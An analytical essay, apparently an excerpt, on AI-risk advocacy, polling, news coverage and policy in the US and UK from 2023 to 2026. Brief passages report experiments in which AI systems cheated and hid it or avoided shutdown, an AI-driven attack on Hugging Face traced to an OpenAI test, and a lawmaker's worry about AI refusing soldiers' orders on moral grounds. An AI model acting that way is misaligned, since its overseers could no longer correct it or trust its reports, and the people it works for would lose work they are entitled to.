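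Wasil's informal survey is interesting but doesn't show much about whether public advocacy backfires. People who are asked what annoys them in meetings will talk about manners and preparation. A staffer can enjoy a conversation about superintelligence and still advise their boss to avoid the bill the visitor supports.

The grantmaker answered that a more radical request needs a better explanation from its advocate and usually a more complicated procedure. Amending an existing export-control law is much simpler than creating an agency to license the training of AI models. The grantmaker also distinguished warnings from drastic requests, which Wasil had grouped together. The grantmaker thought the CAIS statement and Hinton's departure from Google had been great, but they were warnings and did not involve asking any particular government to do anything drastic. This seems to me the most useful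 distinction in the exchange, and Wasil's evidence is much stronger for warnings than for drastic requests.

*You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, a later EA Forum essay, rejects using the window as a guide at all. An advocate trying to move it would have to predict how allies, opponents and journalists will react to a statement, and then to one another. The essay's main example is "Defund the Police". According to the essay, activists took up the slogan in 2020 partly to make milder reforms look moderate, but Republicans attached it to every Democrat on the ballot and the milder reforms suffered too. One reader agreed that some people reason this way, but could also imagine supporters of the slogan who simply meant it. The essay also warns against tidy stories told after the event, and its own example is one.

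The essay usually advises people to say what they think is true, which is close to Wasil's high-directness advocacy. It is more critical of effective altruists who kept quiet, arguing that they softened their language about extinction for years to protect their credibility, and then a new technology changed the debate without them. But it leaves open whether plain speaking works as well in legislative negotiations, and Wasil most wanted to use it in congressional offices.

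### Attention as a limited resource

When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the risk of extinction from AI, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, called his alarm a distraction from more pressing threats, above all the corporations that control AI, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. In June she described the extinction story as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. She warned in a Thomson Reuters Foundation interview, carried by Malay Mail (2023), that the technology industry might gain too much influence over AI regulation, and said that meaningful rules would come from pressure by the people most at risk of harm. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized—it’s worse than that*,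 treated her view as one of at least three extreme positions competing for public attention.

Her criticism is mostly about power. Legislators have limited time, and if the heads of AI companies persuade them to spend it on a hypothetical machine, they will have less for surveillance, bias or working conditions. This criticism applies fairly directly to Wasil, because his March list quoted AI executives to show that the worry was respectable, and he helped draft a statement that several of those executives signed.

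Later that year, someone who worked in AI governance tested the charge in an EA Forum post, using five lines of evidence. This person was closer to the extinction camp than to Whittaker's.

- **Policy.** Biden's order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections. The British summit points the other way, since three of its four sessions on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.
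- **Google searches.** In a simple causal model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that nothing unmeasured drives both kinds of search, which the author admitted is false.
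- **Twitter followers.** Well-known critics of present harms gained followers at least as fast as before, and Whittaker was among those whose numbers jumped. Followers are a rough measure of attention and a worse one of influence.
- **Funding.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than in any earlier grant the author listed. But foundations can take many months to decide, so a change in their priorities might not have shown up yet.
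- **Environmentalism.** The author looked for a parallel in whether climate change had drawn attention from air pollution, and found no clear answer.

The author concluded that the evidence gave "some reason" to think there had been no distraction so far, and it supports little more than that. The search results are also slightly less favourable than the post's summary suggests. The summary lists copyright as the only possible exception, but the author's table also shows a small drop in interest in "AI ethics" that is statistically distinguishable from zero.

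Better evidence on public opinion came from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI catastrophe, others saw headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which every group rated as more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered people's estimates of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but this result was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest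 experiment did not reproduce it.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites this result to argue that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because Whittaker was talking about regulators and companies, and reading five headlines in a survey is very different from being lobbied. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

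*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the claim, sometimes made by critics, that talk of extinction created the hype and investment around AI. ChatGPT could easily have caused both the investment and the fear. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they could do that without mentioning extinction. In the Senate hearing of May 2023, the discussion instead moved away from extinction when Blumenthal took a sentence about it to be about jobs.

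### Too much alarm, or too little

Some readers of the March post thought the widening was bad in itself. One commenter under Akash's list argued that people give bad news more weight than good, so the public would hear about the danger and not about progress in making AI safe. This commenter thought humanity would almost certainly survive, and that there was even room for developers to go faster.

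Another commenter had liked AI safety when it meant research on making models reliable and understandable, but felt that it had since turned into fear and opposition to progress. The commenter thought that if the movement succeeded, governments might ban open models, which anyone can download and modify, and shut down OpenAI's competitors, after which OpenAI might decide to stop at GPT-4. The commenter believed opponents of nuclear power had killed it off "in a vaguely analogous way", and feared that China or a wartime military project would build advanced AI anyway, or else that humanity would agree to halt progress indefinitely.

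In the most careful reply's hypothetical example, companies build advanced AI in 2037, but researchers working at full speed do not learn how to make it safe until 2042. Even good progress on safety would then come too late unless the AI was delayed by five years. The argument is sound if the real dates are anything like these, which the first commenter denied. It also does not answer the nuclear comparison, since a government that tries to delay a technology by five years may end up delaying it by fifty. Wasil's post had not called for a ban or delay, but the complaint does apply to the system of government approval he proposed a month later.

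Others thought the shift was far too slow. Otto, who co-wrote one of the *TIME* articles on Wasil's list, wanted everyone who hoped for international coordination to "give all they have" to speeding up the shift. He also said that robust proposals for regulation were lacking, so he was asking for more than publicity.

An EA Forum post from early May 2023 went much further. Its author believed humanity might have only "a matter of months" to impose strict global limits on the computing power and data used to train AI. The post called for an indefinite worldwide pause, a public outcry by more than 100 million people, and action by the UN Security Council. It advised new safety researchers to switch to advocacy unless they were geniuses or had had a real flash of insight, and told everyone to stop hedging by default. The author thought a taboo could provide much of the enforcement, as it has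 with human cloning.

One reader replied that progress in hardware had slowed, that recordings from phones and cameras might do little to improve how well a model writes code, and that hostility towards AI companies could itself be irresponsible. More than three years have passed since the post appeared. A pause might still have been a good idea, but the warning about crying wolf applies to deadlines like this one.

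### Where the sides part

Whether regulation comes without advocacy depends partly on the kind of regulation. The regulation Barnett expects by default could plausibly include tests and reporting rules, but it is harder to see it including the worldwide halt that some of his critics wanted. One critic said that little short of a halt would reduce his alarm much, and guessed that the real disagreement was about how hard it is to make AI safe. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett is optimistic about this. He argues that judging an AI's actions is usually easier than producing them, so people can train a model slightly smarter than themselves and then use it to help train the next. Someone who believes this needs much less from governments. *Warning shots*, another EA Forum post, raises a different doubt about whether regulation would come by default, since a public split into separate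 information bubbles may not respond to an alarming event as it once might have.

The dispute over radical requests is largely about whether there is time to build on small wins. Wasil thought that anyone who considers voluntary standards inadequate should give more credit to groups that push for stronger policies. The grantmaker conceded that if there is no time to build on small wins, it is better to take a 2% chance on a policy that would work. But the grantmaker argued that even someone who expects only five years will be better placed in 2029 after winning a little in 2024 and a little more in 2026. Neither cited systematic research on whether radical requests help or hurt moderate ones, and the grantmaker had asked readers for some.

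People also disagree about how long public attention lasts, and those who fear losing it give opposite advice. The writer who warned of a backlash wanted advocates to pace themselves. Another EA Forum post from mid-2023 argued that the AI safety community might be at the peak of its influence and should hurry to build relationships with officials, journalists and academics, even if its own research suffered somewhat. Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now*, wrote that the window had not stayed open after the launch of ChatGPT, but that a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had blown it open again. If attention comes in bursts like this, advocates could prepare a draft bill before the next one, since they have little control over when it arrives.

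## What happened to the debate and to policy after 2023

In March 2023, Wasil forecast that AI risk would keep becoming more mainstream. Judged by public worry, he was wrong for at least the first year and a half. When YouGov repeated its question about AI ending the human race in November 2023, 43% of 1,989 US adults were very or somewhat concerned, slightly fewer than in April. At the end of 2024, a survey of 1,110 adults put the figure at 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. That ten-point drop from April 2023 is too large to be sampling noise.

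By September 2026 worry had risen again, mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The overall share must have risen too, unless moderates became much less worried.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a much higher figure at the end of that month, with 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% of them very concerned. This question is closer to Monmouth's than to YouGov's, because a person can agree that AI could threaten humanity without expecting it to end humanity. Monmouth found 55% worried in January 2023, but the 18-point gap isn't a clean measure of change, because the two questions are worded differently and Quinnipiac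 polled people just after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own.

Asked to choose, 52% of the same respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Some 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

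### What the news covered

Wasil's list of articles could not show how much of the news about AI concerned extinction. The best evidence comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They searched a database of online news for 40 AI-related keywords and managed to download 31,252 English-language articles, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out the articles that described effects of AI and summarise every harm it found. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles and sorted each into one of seven categories of risk. On 300 harms that the researchers had sorted by hand, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

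The table gives the share of articles that mentioned each of the five main kinds of risk. One article can count under several.

| Kind of risk | United States | Highest of the six countries |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% | 44.6% (South Africa) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | 38.6% (Australia) |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 25.9% (Israel) |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% | 21.4% (Israel) |
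| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.9% (Australia) |

The fourth row includes extinction and loss of control, but also chatbots with weak guardrails, so fears for humanity's survival account for only part of that 20%. This makes it unlikely that extinction crowded other harms out of the news, as critics like Whittaker feared it would. Somebody who followed the news in these years probably heard about jobs and deepfakes far more often than about AI killing everyone.

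The study can't show whether coverage of extinction grew or shrank, because it pools almost three years of articles. It also leaves out most paywalled articles, and several outlets on Wasil's list have paywalls.

### What lawmakers would say

A larger set of meetings like Wasil's in 2023 has since taken place in the UK. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), began approaching members of the UK's parliaments in late 2024. In May 2025, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had briefed more than 70 politicians from several parties. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

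Her experience resembles Wasil's. Cold emails worked better than she had expected. About 80 to 85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and they were glad to have a chance to ask "silly questions". She warned, as he had, that politicians are polite to everyone, and she judged the meetings by what people did afterwards.

But she did two things that Wasil had not. She put extinction at the centre of the conversation, usually by handing over the CAIS statement, which Wasil had once greeted with "meh", and letting the politician read down the list of signatories. She found that this worked better than making the claim on her own authority. She also asked politicians to publicly sign ControlAI's own statement, and one in three agreed. People had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

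Wasil's regret that he had played down loss of control therefore looks justified, at least for Britain. It's less clear how much signing the statement shows about a politician's own views. The statement begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives consider reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The rest, which signatories assert themselves, is about national security and binding regulation. A cautious politician could sign it without personally predicting extinction.

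*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatures by May 2026. When the campaign began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. About half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. Eleven MPs had also sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, though the Commons had not yet considered it. lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, use these results to argue for giving ControlAI more money. The signature count is more trustworthy than that argument because the signatures are public.

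American politicians had become more outspoken too. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said at a hearing of the House committee on China that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". In April 2026 a House subcommittee's discussion "took a turn toward the existential", according to an article republished by Rep. Dave Min's office. The members' complaints were more varied than that phrase implies. One worried about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data, another about AI-generated pornography, and a third about AI refusing on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force.

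By September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley was demanding that OpenAI answer 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, which IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* traces to one of OpenAI's own tests. Hawley was writing about "AI models going rogue", whereas Senator Blumenthal had been concerned about jobs in 2023.

### What governments enacted

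Government policy changed much less than the debate did. A bipartisan group of senators published an AI policy roadmap in 2024. In the introduction, which is on Sen. Chuck Schumer's official website, they mention possible doomsday scenarios alongside changes to the workforce and national security. Congress did not turn the roadmap into a law regulating advanced AI.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research organisation, says the bill more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. He wanted a much stronger bill, so his description is ungenerous.

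President Trump then rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025. The grantmaker had used the order's reporting requirement as an example of a ratchet, but it was easy to reverse because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders. A statute would have been more difficult to pass, but also to repeal, which partly supports Wasil's interest in Congress.

Federal activity on AI picked up in the summer of 2026. In the first days of June, the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security, and OpenAI published a blueprint with concrete proposals for federal regulation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had also drafted a bill called the Great American AI Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision.

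On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord is much weaker than the government approval system Wasil proposed in 2023, because companies can abandon their commitments.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026, but it is not law. Shortly before he introduced it, IAPP reported that he was planning a bill to ban AI companies from developing superintelligence and to pause AI development more broadly.

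In March 2023, one of Wasil's readers could not name a single American policymaker who had discussed existential risk. Three and a half years later, a senator could introduce a bill to ban the technology outright and still be seen as normal, if left-wing. The bill is good evidence of what a politician can say, but very little evidence of what Congress will pass, since any member can introduce one.

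### Parties and companies

Wasil worried that AI risk might become a partisan issue, and among voters this has started to happen. In a poll from 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In 2023, conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried about extinction from AI than liberals.

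Some surveys show a political split over AI, but one by Clearer Thinking, which studies psychology and reasoning, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. All the factors in its model together explained only 8% of the variation in concern. The measure of concern combines 16 separate worries, so it could hide a split over one or two of them.

The change of president may explain why liberals moved and conservatives did not, though this is a guess. Wasil once remarked that each American party tends to assume that whatever the other side's president did was bad, and in 2026 the president promoting AI was a Republican. The conservative press is probably not the reason. Allaham and colleagues found that, up to October 2024, right-wing American outlets writing about AI safety tended to discuss extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets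 tended to discuss unreliable chatbots.

Politicians have divided less clearly along party lines than voters. Hawley and Sanders agree about AI but very little else. In Britain, leticiagarcia (2025), who wrote the LessWrong post, told Wasil that a politician's background mattered more than their party. The Labour government had kept the AI Safety Institute that its Conservative predecessor founded, though it changed the name.

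Companies had far better access to British ministers than campaigners did. By lgonza and a co-author's count, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. ControlAI was mostly trying to meet backbenchers, so the comparison is a little unfair, and ministers have ordinary reasons to talk to companies. Still, the gap in access helps to explain why the government hasn't introduced binding regulation even though 125 politicians support it.

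### Courage or better models

Soares thinks advocates' own timidity has held them back. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, from the summer of 2025, he argues that people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so, "loudly and often", and not act as if the belief were shameful. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests, urged to speak their minds, suggested only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a worry about superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years.

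Soares's main evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is impressive for a book with that title. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who had praised it privately would do so in public. By Soares's own account, then, the Overton window was much narrower for public statements than for private conversation.

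Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to say plainly that AI could cause extinction and to write strict rules. After the veto, one of them, a friend of his, concluded that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He noted that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had criticised AI regulation as a gift to China or to large incumbent companies, and took this as a sign that politicians had never understood the danger. He reasoned that a bill asking for annual reports did not suggest that everyone's life was at stake. He admits that the veto fits both explanations and does not show which is right.

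A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares didn't name anyone. He recalled saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. His argument for courage is therefore about changing the public debate, and it could be right even if courage loses votes on a particular bill.

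The same commenter thought the window in Washington had moved "almost entirely as a result of AI capabilities getting better". Soares disagreed. He had begun meeting congressional staffers in the summer of 2023, and the way they received him was a large part of why he proposed the book to Yudkowsky. The dinner took place in late 2024, before the releases credited with changing minds in Washington. He also thought that stories of AI cheating and hiding it, or avoiding shutdown in experiments, persuaded people at least as much as greater capability did, and that blunt advocates deserved credit for telling Congress about them.

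His dates show that officials were receptive earlier than many people assume, and Wasil's meetings that summer support this. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already come out, so the dates don't show that advocacy made officials receptive. The polls don't fit either man's account well. Public concern fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024, even though models improved a great deal and advocates were busy throughout. It was high again in September 2026, after an AI system had attacked a company. Alarming events may affect public concern more than steady technical progress or campaigning does.

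Advocacy has a clearer effect at the next stage. Hardly any British politicians would have signed a statement about superintelligence if nobody had brought them one. Better AI models may explain why they were willing to listen, but advocates still had to email them and follow up.

### How much effort moved

Wasil wanted more people in the AI safety community to do outreach, and some did. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the organisation had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries, along with more than 90 congressional offices, by March 2026. ControlAI had only 9 to 15 employees in 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on the British parliaments. The equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff did the briefings in Congress over about nine months. By comparison, Wasil had held 50 to 70 meetings there on his own in two months. These figures cover a single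 organisation, and technical research was growing too, so the balance between research and outreach may not have shifted much.

Wasil also helped start the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress directly for safety legislation. In January 2024 it gathered speakers from four organisations to brief House staff on Biden's order and on what they still needed from Congress, as Center for AI Policy's *January 2024 House Briefing on Navigating AI's Future* (2024) records. That spring it published a model bill with a permit system for the most powerful AI, which was what staffers had asked Wasil for the year before. Congress did not pass it. Although the Center had done almost everything Wasil recommended, it could not rely on the community for funding, and in 2025 it ran short of money and appealed publicly for donations to stay open.

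### Wasil's own review

Around the beginning of 2025, Wasil reviewed his dialogue with hath for LessWrong's annual look back at older posts. He was still pleased with it but changed some of his advice. He no longer thought it very useful to tell officials that AI matters for national security, because they had accepted this. He wanted clear explanations of particular dangers, especially misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). He also wanted draft legislation and memos with specific requests for specific agencies.

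Wasil conceded a good deal to Ngo by requesting draft text, since Ngo had told him in 2023 that the field was short of concrete proposals. He went further that May in a comment to García Martínez, saying he was meeting more policymakers who understood the problem at least a little and were confused about what to do. He had also come to think that explaining loss of control, which hardly arises with other technologies, was more important than convincing people that AI has big risks.

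He thought advocates should write less for opponents on the internet and more for a "reasonable newcomer", such as a national security expert whose boss has just told them to find out about advanced AI. He suggested studying arms agreements and the government's response to shocks such as the 2008 financial crisis and Covid, in case AI caused a similar shock.

Wasil's most important request was for people to explain why Washington's "standard playbook" for dangerous technologies does not work for AI. As he describes it, the playbook is for the United States to develop the technology first, because the main threat is an adversary getting there sooner. An official who accepts that AI is dangerous but has only this playbook will therefore want to build it faster. By 2025 advocates had largely persuaded officials that AI matters for security, which by Wasil's reasoning could make things worse.

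That year, an interviewer asked Vance, by then vice president, whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. MIRI's essay treats this as encouraging, since he was at least discussing the real issue. But he was still reasoning in terms of a race with China. Wasil's answer is that this reasoning fails if AI is misaligned, because the country that wins the race may be unable to control what it has built. He advised making that argument in terms of American interests, since US officials would judge even a treaty with China that way.
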